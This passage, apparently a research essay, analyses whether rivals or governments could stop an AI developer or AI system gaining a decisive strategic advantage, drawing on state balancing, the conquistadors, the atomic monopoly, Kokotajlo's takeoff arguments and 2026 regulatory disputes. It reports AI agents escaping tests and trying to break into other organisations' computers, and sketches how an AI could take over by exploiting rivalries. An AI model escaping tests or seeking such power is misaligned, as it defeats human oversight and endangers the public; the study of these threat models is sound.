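A modern government rarely needs soldiers to control a company. It can order banks to freeze the company's accounts and send officers to seize its computers, and the possibility of force is usually enough to make the company comply. It can also tax profits before the company uses them to gain power, or withhold permission to do business. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to start.

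Personal liability can deter a crime even when it would be profitable for the company, because the managers who risk prison do not collect all of the profit, as in Arbital's murder example. Personal liability would be much less effective if AI systems made the decisions, unless the law held a human responsible for them.

All of these tools work only if the government wants to use them. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a company could take over a government without fighting it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage), he imagines a corporation gaining control of the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", usually after AI systems that it built or bought have taken over the corporation itself. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead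 to win a war easily, but doubted that a smaller entity such as a company could. Kokotajlo replies that small organisations often gain control of large ones. If he is right, a company weaker than a country could still take control of it and use its strength.

Small countries have been vulnerable to corporate power. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader, financed a coup in Honduras, and the new president rewarded his company with land and tax exemptions. Influence can also be cheap compared with what is at stake. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth over $4.1 trillion. All organisations together report spending about a thousandth of that each year on lobbying the US federal government.

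Still, no single company has been able to use its money to run a large modern state. Companies want different things, so they lobby against one another, and voters and officials have aims of their own. A company also can't sue a politician who takes its help and then breaks his promises. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was among the Russian businessmen who backed Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996 and profited greatly from the state's sale of its assets. In 2003, under the next president, prosecutors arrested him, and the main part of his oil company soon came under state ownership.

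Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing about what AI might make possible than about what companies have done so far. An AI system could draft a different message for every voter and keep track of every official's promises, which no lobbying firm can do. Governments might also come to depend so heavily on a company's AI for advice that they could no longer judge that company independently. Other companies with good AI could compete for the same influence, but this competition would offer less protection as one company pulled ahead.

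### Who prevails over AI developers in 2026?

Governments have started to use some of these powers on AI developers. The mildest example is an accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. News of an FTC investigation into AI companies came out the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

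In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, legally requiring them to provide information, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The subpoenas followed several incidents in which the companies' AI agents escaped from tests or tried to get into other organisations' computers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and reportedly plans to question top executives. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI a day earlier under consumer-protection laws.

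These powers are real, but they don't fit the problem well. Consumer-protection law is good at punishing a company that misled its customers, but it may not be able to stop a company from training a dangerous system that it never sells. The FTC's chairman also sits on a White House AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with keeping American industry ahead than with regulating it. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead has a reason to go easy on them, though this doesn't prove that anyone has captured the agency.

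The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the company to reduce risks, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. But a company that withdrew a model from Europe could still use it elsewhere.

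The most direct test of strength so far has been between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Anthropic allowed the military to use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

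Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the department had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department. Both rulings can stand because the cases involved different laws, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The California case depended on a law about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant.

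Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

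Neither side has won completely. The department has removed Anthropic as a supplier for refusing its terms, and it can forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for it. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions, and other federal agencies may still buy its products, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A state that can overrule a developer can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones. In this dispute the company was the one insisting on limits, the reverse of the usual picture of a government protecting the public from a reckless company.

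The department mainly feared that Anthropic could build restrictions into Claude that would stop it from performing tasks the military needed. This is a mild form of the dependence that could give a company power over a government. The government could drop Anthropic, which was much easier because other companies sold comparable models. If one developer had been years ahead of the rest, removing its AI would have meant giving up the best system available, and officials might have decided that they could not do without it.

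## What stops the strongest state?

No court or police force can restrain a powerful government the way it can restrain a company. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions on states, but any of its five permanent members can veto sanctions against itself. If something keeps the strongest state from taking over the world, it must be other states, its own weaknesses, or its own choice. States are therefore a better test of the parity explanation than firms are.

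According to one reply to Grace, states are a better comparison than companies for the most powerful AI systems, because states are the most powerful organisations. In the reply's thought experiment, we make contact with a sister Earth where nobody has ever formed a group larger than a family. Its people expect bigger organisations to be more productive, but some fear a catastrophe and ask us for advice. It would be a mistake to tell them about corporations and leave out governments. Some governments have also escaped their rivals more fully than any company has. A totalitarian state can destroy nearly all organised opposition at home, though it still faces other states abroad.

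### Why states should combine against the strongest

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form in 1979. States have no common ruler to protect them, so each has to look after its own safety. If one becomes much stronger than the rest, it could conquer them, and they can't be sure it won't. They therefore have a reason to oppose it even if it has done nothing to them yet. Waltz concluded that "in international politics, success leads to failure", a remark quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994).

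Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will balance against the strongest state, including by copying its weapons and methods. As a result, most groups of states should have two or more leading powers, and any period with only one should be short. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests the claim about behaviour separately from the claim about its result.

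The theory also predicts that the leader's neighbours will balance more than distant states, because they are likely to be its first victims and don't have to send their armies far. Strong states should balance more than weak ones, because a weak state adds little to a coalition and the leader may destroy it for joining.

The alternative is *bandwagoning*, or siding with the strongest state. A weak state may do it out of fear, but Schweller emphasises states that do it for gain. Italy, for example, joined Germany's war against France in June 1940, when France was nearly beaten and there seemed to be spoils to share.

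Balancing can fail because states free ride. Kaufman and colleagues add that states may not know whom to balance against. When several powers want to dominate, a coalition that defeats one may make it easier for another to succeed.

### How often balancing has worked

Modern Europe fits the theory well. Coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany (twice), and no state has controlled the whole continent for long. But scholars developed the theory to explain Europe, so European history can't show that it applies elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore tests it on cases from outside modern Europe.

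In their coding, a state has *hegemony* over another if it effectively controls the other's foreign policy, and it dominates a system if it controls most of that system. The Roman Empire qualifies even though it never conquered some of its neighbours, such as the Parthians. An alliance counts as balancing only if it aims to stop the state that might dominate everyone. States that join the strongest power against a local enemy count as bandwagoning.

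| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | 900–600 BC | Assyria came to dominate it |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BC | The Greeks stopped Persia's advance into Europe |
| Mediterranean | Around 200 BC | Rome was on its way to dominating it |
| Northern India | 600–232 BC | One kingdom absorbed its neighbours and became the Mauryan Empire |
| China | To 221 BC | Qin conquered its rivals |
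| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, which Spain conquered |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China stood above its neighbours, which mostly governed themselves |

Kaufman and colleagues write that these cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". They also counted how many decades a much larger set of systems spent with one, two or more leading powers. Oxford University Press (2019) says this survey covers more than forty state systems over 7,500 years, and that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. The detailed cases therefore seem to include an unusually large share of empires. The better estimate of how often power stays balanced is about half, which is still far too low for a supposed law of politics.

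*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weak version might be consistent with it if it claimed that states often try to balance, but not that they will succeed.

These results weaken the parity explanation, but they also allow a test that was missing for firms, because some states did lose their serious rivals. If rivals had been the only limit, Assyria, Rome and Qin should have kept growing. Assyria instead fell to a coalition of its enemies within a few decades of its greatest extent. The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after unifying China. Rome lasted for centuries but mostly stopped expanding, although many of the peoples on its borders were much weaker.

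Armies grew weaker and orders took longer to arrive the further they travelled from the capital. The political scientist Robert Gilpin called this the *loss-of-strength gradient*. Kaufman and colleagues find that empires grew larger and more stable when rulers found better ways to govern and send messages. This is good evidence for the internal-limits explanation, at least for empires that relied on horses and ships to carry orders. An AI that could send a copy of itself to govern each province would have much less trouble with distance.

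### Why states rarely combine against sea powers

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found only partial support in the past five centuries for the theory that states combine against the strongest. Great powers often combined against a state that threatened to dominate Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power in the global maritime system was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it, and the alliances with it were larger.

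Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers. Victorian Britain could bankrupt a foreign textile industry without invading the country. The finding is a problem for the parity explanation because it means an actor can become very powerful without provoking a coalition, as long as its rivals do not expect it to invade. An AI developer that sold useful services to every government might resemble a sea power more than Napoleon, and so might not provoke a coalition.

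The lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War fits this pattern. Scholars disagree about whether the world is still unipolar. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States is still far more powerful than every country except China, and safely ahead of China. A reply on the Cato Institute website objects that their own measures of power suggest the opposite. But rough parity can hold even if Brooks and Wohlforth are right. The United States could not safely conquer even one rival, Russia, because Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons.

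### How Qin beat six rivals

Seven large states fought over China in the fourth and third centuries BC, and by 221 BC Qin had conquered the other six. They had seen the danger and formed coalitions against Qin. *Balancing in Ancient China* lists eleven coalitions between 353 and 241 BC. The two against Wei and the one against Qi succeeded, but only four of the eight against Qin did.

| Years BC | States that joined against Qin | Result |
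|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu (the last two sent no troops) | Failed |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Succeeded |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Failed |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Succeeded |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Failed |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Succeeded |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Succeeded |
| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Failed |

Qin's six rivals never all fought it together. Both two-member coalitions failed, while four of the six larger ones succeeded, but success meant only that the allies pushed Qin back for a while. The coalition of 284 BC nearly destroyed the state of Qi, but no coalition ever came that close to destroying Qin.

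Qi Haixia argues that Qin's rivals misjudged its ambitions. States at the time tolerated a neighbour that seized some cities or annexed a medium-sized state, but annexing another major power broke the rules. Wei and Qi broke them early and provoked fierce opposition. Qin took land piece by piece and did not try to annex all the major states until it was much stronger than any of them.

The list of coalitions supports this theory only modestly. Four of the five coalitions against a state that had violently annexed a large state succeeded, compared with three of the other six. If one more coalition in the first group had failed, the two groups would look much the same. The support also depends on the three coalitions in the first group against Wei and Qi, which all succeeded, while one of the two against Qin failed.

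Qin also worked to split its opponents. It made separate deals with individual states, and later allied with distant ones while it attacked those nearby. The state of Qi, at the opposite end of China, stayed neutral for the last four decades of the struggle. Five states, including Qin, had almost wiped it out in 284 BC, so it had little reason to rescue the other four.

Under the contest formula with m = 2, one of seven equally strong states has about a 3% chance of beating the other six together. If it fights them one at a time and gains nothing from winning, its chance of beating all six falls to about 1.6%. But if it absorbs the strength of each state it beats, the chance rises to about 32%. Its first fight is even, its second is two against one, and by the last it is six times as strong as its opponent. Dividing its enemies therefore helped Qin mainly because it could turn conquered land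 into soldiers and grain.

Qin's rivals had several better options. They could have weakened Qin permanently in one of the wars they won, while the state of Qi was still strong. They could also have spared Qi in 284 BC, since it was the natural leader of a coalition. Qi Haixia compares the state with Britain, which was at the edge of Europe, kept fighting Napoleon and paid other states to fight him too. And they could have stopped seizing one another's land, as Yan tried to do in 251 BC when it attacked Zhao soon after Zhao had fought two exhausting campaigns against Qin.

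Rivals could also copy Qin, which owed much of its strength to reforms by a minister named Shang Yang, and they did carry out reforms of their own. But Kaufman and colleagues point out that such reforms usually hurt powerful people at home, who then resist them. A noble who would lose his estate under a reform may prefer to risk a foreign conquest that might never come. In this case, internal weakness destroyed parity because it was the rivals who were weak internally.

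### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he controlled Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, which had millions of subjects. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, and by the end of 1533 the Spaniards held the Inca capital.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that taking over the world doesn't require more power than everyone else combined. He argues that a would-be conqueror need not begin as a major state or outgrow the rest of the world for a while. The Spaniards did neither, and their technology was only modestly better than that of the people they defeated. If a small group of people could do this, an AI with a modest lead might be able to do something similar.

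It is hard to say how much the technology mattered. Before reading detailed histories, Kokotajlo guessed in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that steel armour mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. He gave this exact ranking only a 20% chance of being right. Guns were slow to reload, and he expected them to be useful mainly for shock.

Disease is the main rival explanation. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn, killed the new emperor and a large part of the population, and left far fewer people to defend it when Cortés returned. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor several years before the Spanish conquest. His sons then fought a civil war over the succession, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when Pizarro captured him.

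Kokotajlo uses his third case to argue that Europeans could win without help from disease. Between 1510 and 1515 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. But these cities were on the coast, where he could attack them with ships' guns. The Portuguese didn't conquer the large empires inland, and for more than two centuries Europeans held little more than forts and harbours in most of Asia and Africa. The comparison suggests that European technology was enough to take ports, but that conquering whole empires so quickly also required disease or something else the Portuguese lacked.

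Local allies were at least as important. Native soldiers made up about 98% of Cortés's army even before the Aztecs fell. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for decades. When Cortés fled Tenochtitlan, the Tlaxcalans sheltered him, and without them he would probably have died in Mexico.

The Tlaxcalans did what balance-of-power theory recommends. They joined with others against the strongest state they knew, and they won, but they misjudged who would be the greatest threat afterwards. Kaufman and colleagues describe this problem, in which balancing against one power clears the way for another. The conquest of Mexico is worrying as an example of a newcomer using other people's rivalries, rather than of 500 men beating an empire. Even a balance of power among his opponents would not have stopped Cortés if each of them had wanted his help against the others.

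Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion had not changed. His argument shows that a conqueror does not need to start out stronger than everyone else. But it understates how much support the Spaniards had. Ships kept bringing men, horses and weapons from Spain's colonies in the Caribbean, so Cortés could draw on the resources of a much larger society.

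The defeated peoples also had little time to learn from the invaders. Where people survived long enough to copy them, the Spanish advantage shrank. The Mapuche of southern Chile, for example, who had no single ruler for the Spaniards to capture, took up horses within a few decades and stayed largely independent until the 1880s.

### How long a lead would have been enough?

The industrial powers had far better weapons than Cortés did. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if one of them had moved far ahead of the others. He imagines sending all of 1939 Germany back in time, and estimates that it would be about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which would give it roughly a 91% chance of winning. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the world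 of thirty years earlier.

The estimate is a guess, and probably too high, because winning battles is much easier than governing a planet. Germany in 1939 also depended heavily on imported oil, and the world produced far less of it in 1910. But the argument does not depend on the exact figure. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken most of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had let it. They kept one another in check because none was anywhere near thirty years ahead of the rest.

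Leads stayed short partly because technology spread to rivals. Britain banned the export of many of its new machines and for a time forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but smugglers and entrepreneurs still got designs and workers out. Japan had almost no modern industry when American warships arrived in 1853, yet it defeated Russia in a major war in 1905. It was able to buy foreign ships, hire foreign engineers and send students abroad because the industrial countries were competing to sell to it.

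### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For four years one state had a weapon that no other state could match, so that period looks like the best opportunity anyone has had to take over the world.

At first, however, the United States had too few atomic bombs: about nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty in 1948. Crews needed days to assemble each one, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. One bomb could destroy the centre of a city, but the Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost around 27 million people. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to make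 the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

The United States therefore had a monopoly on atomic bombs without a decisive strategic advantage. The bombs did not even stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The American numerical lead was greatest after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five.

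Some people wanted the United States to use its lead in atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of the weapons, and von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking it. The US government instead proposed in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. By 1947 the United States had cut its armed forces from twelve million people to about one and a half million, because voters wanted the soldiers home. It could also have tried to sabotage the Soviet bomb project, much as some people now propose doing to dangerous AI projects, but it did not know where all the important sites were.

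American officials also thought they had more time. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the general who had run the Manhattan Project had expected the Soviets to need much longer. A government that knew it had only a year left might have acted differently.

American restraint probably contributed to the result, but it is hard to distinguish from inability because the arsenal was so small. We can also infer little from the episode about what Stalin or Hitler would have done with the same monopoly. The United States gained a lot of influence without conquering anyone. In April 1949, while the United States was still the only nuclear power, ten Western European countries joined it and Canada in founding the North Atlantic Treaty Organization. This fits Levy and Thompson's finding that states tend to ally with the leading sea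 power.

The United States had the atomic bomb about four years before the Soviet Union, but its lead in knowledge was much shorter. By the summer of 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and train staff. Kokotajlo takes the delay as evidence that a leader can stay ahead even after spies have got in. The United States did stay ahead for those years, but the length of the delay depended on how long it took to build factories. A rival that stole a finished AI model could start running it as soon as it had enough computers.

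### Why the world has stayed multipolar

For most of history, distance did more than balancing to keep any one state from ruling the world. Qin ruled China while Rome was fighting for control of the western Mediterranean, and neither could have sent an army to the other. Balancing failed in both regions, and the world still had many powers only because no state could reach all of them.

Steamships and telegraphs removed much of that protection in the nineteenth century. Since then, rivals have copied advances fast enough to keep most leads short, and coalitions have stopped the states that tried to conquer their neighbours. Those coalitions often had help from outside. Russia and the United States developed at the edges of the European system and joined it in time to decide the wars against Napoleon and Germany. The system now covers the whole planet, so no powerful outsider is left to join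 a coalition. Nuclear weapons have partly made up for this, since a state with enough of them can deter a stronger one without allies.

The world has not needed all of these protections at once, because one can replace another. Several failed together when Spain conquered the Aztecs. Spanish ships had overcome the distance, the Aztecs had no time to copy Spanish weapons, and the local coalition had formed against the Aztecs rather than the Spanish. An AI system might weaken the same protections if it could act everywhere at once, use methods its opponents could not understand, and offer each of them help against the others.

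We have only one planet to study, and very few of its states could have reached every part of it. Suppose there have been three real opportunities for world domination, such as Britain's in the nineteenth century and America's after 1945 and again after 1991. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a one in five chance of success at the next opportunity. With ten past opportunities, the chance would be one in twelve. These estimates assume that the next opportunity will resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it involves AI.

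The record is also subject to *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be observed. If a state had conquered the world in 1700, historians might now think unification had always been inevitable. People can count the years without a nuclear war only because no such war has wiped everyone out. The records of ancient systems may instead overstate how often one state dominated, because large empires left more writing and monuments than small states that kept one another in check.

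## Can the leading AI project pull away from the others?

States that got ahead in technology during the industrial era seldom stayed ahead for long, because rivals bought, stole or reinvented whatever gave them the advantage. Competition among AI developers has looked much the same so far. That could change once AI systems do most AI research, since each advance would then help the leader find the next one.

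People who disagree about whether the leading AI project can pull away often measure its lead differently. Some measure it in time, as how long the runner-up will take to reach the leader's present position, and others in knowledge, as how much the leader knows that the runner-up doesn't. A project's lead can grow on one measure while it shrinks on the other.

### One breakaway project or many close competitors

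Bostrom and Yudkowsky popularised a scenario called *recursive self-improvement*, in which one project builds an AI good enough at AI research to improve its own design. Each version is better at making improvements than the last, so the AI may leave everyone else behind before they can react. People who expect such a jump often point to chimpanzees, whose brains closely resemble ours even though they have never developed anything like the technology that took humans to the Moon. If a modest change in design once made that much difference to what a species could do, another might do the same for an AI.

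Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that progress would be more gradual. He thinks of intelligence as messy and made up of many parts, which different teams improve separately. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also expected AI to begin as uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading. But the case for gradual progress does not depend on that prediction, and Christiano is now its main defender.

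Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the economy and give its owner almost as much military power. By the time anyone builds the best system, their competitors will have systems nearly as good. Christiano responds to the example of humans far surpassing chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to invent technology. AI companies are deliberately looking for anything that makes their systems more useful, so they are less likely to miss a huge and easy improvement.

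Christiano calls his forecast a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with forecasts of a faster one. He expects the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, whereas a doubling takes 23 years at about 3% annual growth.

If Yudkowsky is right, rough parity may not last, because the leader's opponents may have little more than today's tools when they need to stop it. If Christiano is right, they will have powerful AI of their own, and the leader will be one strong competitor among several. Christiano makes an exception for major countries, which he expects to need less and less time to pull far ahead as technology speeds up. He makes no such exception for companies. To own more computing power than everyone else put together, a company would have to account for a large part of the world's spending, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states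 than an AI project.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a runaway leader

In the 2019 essay that imagined sending Germany back to 1910, Kokotajlo argued that one project might dominate even if progress is as gradual as Christiano expects. Christiano had said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that if a state needed a thirty-year lead to conquer the industrial world, an AI project would need a lead of three years if the world were changing ten times as fast, and about four months if it were changing a hundred times as fast. Technology companies sometimes have leads that long.

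Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the common objection that the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can publish a discovery or hoard it, and everyone can use what the others publish. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 900 discoveries in a year, and the leader makes another 100 and hoards them. The leader has made only a tenth of the discoveries but can use all 1,000, while everyone else can use 900. If knowing more makes it easier to discover things, the gap then grows.

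Hoarding works only if the secrets don't get out. Kokotajlo thought that even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and successful spying would not increase as much, since human spies would still need time to infiltrate an organisation. He also thought a company could afford to hoard for several years. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

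Critics of the essay doubted that a company could get ahead by hoarding its technology. They argued that a company that sells its technology can spend the money on more research, so one that hides it should fall behind. In a booming economy, the backers who could afford the leading project one year might also be relatively poor the next. But a company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works. Google has sold advertising around its search engine for decades while keeping much of the engine secret, and AI developers now sell access to their models in a similar way. Competitors can learn something from a model's answers, but much less than they would from its design. The need for money therefore discourages hoarding less than it first seems to.

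A coalition could also pool its research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo replied that AI progress depends on rare, talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to share than trade. He also replied that a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive strategic advantage. I find the second reply weak, because if most of the world's governments and companies had to combine to stop one developer, and succeeded, balancing would have worked. The first reply depends on how much talent matters compared with computer chips, which allies can pool much more easily.

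Another critic pointed out that the thirty-year figure came from large countries. A country with an eighth of the world economy is three doublings away from matching the whole of it. A project that spends a billion dollars a year makes up about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it is about 17 doublings away. Kokotajlo answered with the example of Cortés, who started with an even smaller share of Mexico's wealth, although disease and native allies were responsible for much of his success.

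### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument after realising that he had confused leads in knowledge with leads in clock time. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the mistake, which all his critics seemed to have missed.

He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is still three seconds behind when it reaches the motorway. Similarly, if every project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the leader's advantage in knowledge grows while its lead in time stays the same.

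Now suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from published research. This is like a wind pushing both cars and providing 90% of the leader's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows only slightly, so the time by which the second car trails the first shrinks sharply as both speed up.

If the leader has 100 private ideas and the runner-up gains 50 new ideas a year, the runner-up is two years behind. If research speeds up tenfold and the runner-up gains 500 a year, the same 100 ideas give the leader a lead of only 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 private ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead during a period of rapid AI progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

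But the leader may not need to stay two years ahead. On Kokotajlo's original assumption, the lead needed for domination shrinks from thirty years to three as progress speeds up. Both leads amount to 1,500 private ideas, at 50 a year before the speed-up and 500 a year after it. A leader with 100 private ideas is 1,400 short in both cases, so the speed-up alone neither helps nor hurts it.

How much general progress must happen before the leader gets from 100 private ideas to 1,500 depends on how many private discoveries it makes for every idea its rivals gain. If it makes one for every ten, the rivals will have gained 14,000 ideas before it reaches the threshold. If it makes three for every ten, they will have gained about 4,700. Faster progress shortens the wait, from 280 years to 28 in the first case, but the rivals still gain just as many ideas first. If useful discoveries start to run out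 before then, the leader never reaches the threshold. The pace matters more if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, because a leader that is always two years ahead will have 1,500 private ideas once the runner-up gains 750 a year.

Secrets also last only a limited time, because rivals steal them or make the same discoveries independently. The number of secrets the leader holds therefore levels off at the number it discovers each year multiplied by the average number of years a secret lasts.

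| Ideas the runner-up gains each year | Average life of a secret | Leader's stock at one private discovery per ten | Leader's stock at three per ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 years | 50 | 150 |
| 500 | 10 years | 500 | 1,500 |
| 500 | 1 year | 50 | 150 |

If research goes ten times as fast while spying and leaking stay at their old human pace, the leader's stock of secrets can become ten times as large, but the leader gains nothing from the speed-up if secrets also leak ten times as fast. One of the people who discussed the retraction with Kokotajlo made a similar point, and Kokotajlo agreed that it would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. Even if AI didn't help spies, it could help others rediscover ideas independently and more quickly, so secrets would probably not last as long as they used to.

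Kokotajlo still thought that a single corporation could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation for that figure, and in the table even a share of about that size is enough only when secrets last a decade.

### How far ahead the leading models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed at the top of the index for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took the top place, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

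These frequent changes are between models, not necessarily between developers, so they can make competition look closer than it is. When o1 reached the top in December 2024, it displaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had been there for 96 days. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months without a break. The index also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, however small. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, kept first place with 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

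The index can be used to convert a lead in capability, and perhaps in knowledge, into time. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. At the faster pace, a gap of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress.

*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Between January and May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by 8 points on average, according to Epoch AI. The lag was four months if catching up means no longer being significantly worse, and six months if it means scoring higher. At the pace before April 2024, the same 8 points would have been a one-year lead. Faster progress in AI has therefore already shortened the lead that a given advantage provides, as Kokotajlo's correction describes.

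The true gap may be somewhat larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers could not have seen. Even so, a lag of several months suggests that competitors can soon learn most of the ideas behind a leading model, or find others that work about as well.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China differ. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Business Today (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap has "effectively closed". Stanford found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

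These findings conflict on who has led, but their estimates of the gap are closer than they seem, since a model that is a few per cent behind on a test can also be several months behind in time. Percentages of a test score are also hard to interpret, for the same reason that ratios of chess ratings are meaningless. On either account, the gap between China and the United States is much smaller than the thirty years, or even the three, in Kokotajlo's argument.

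### Gaps in computing power

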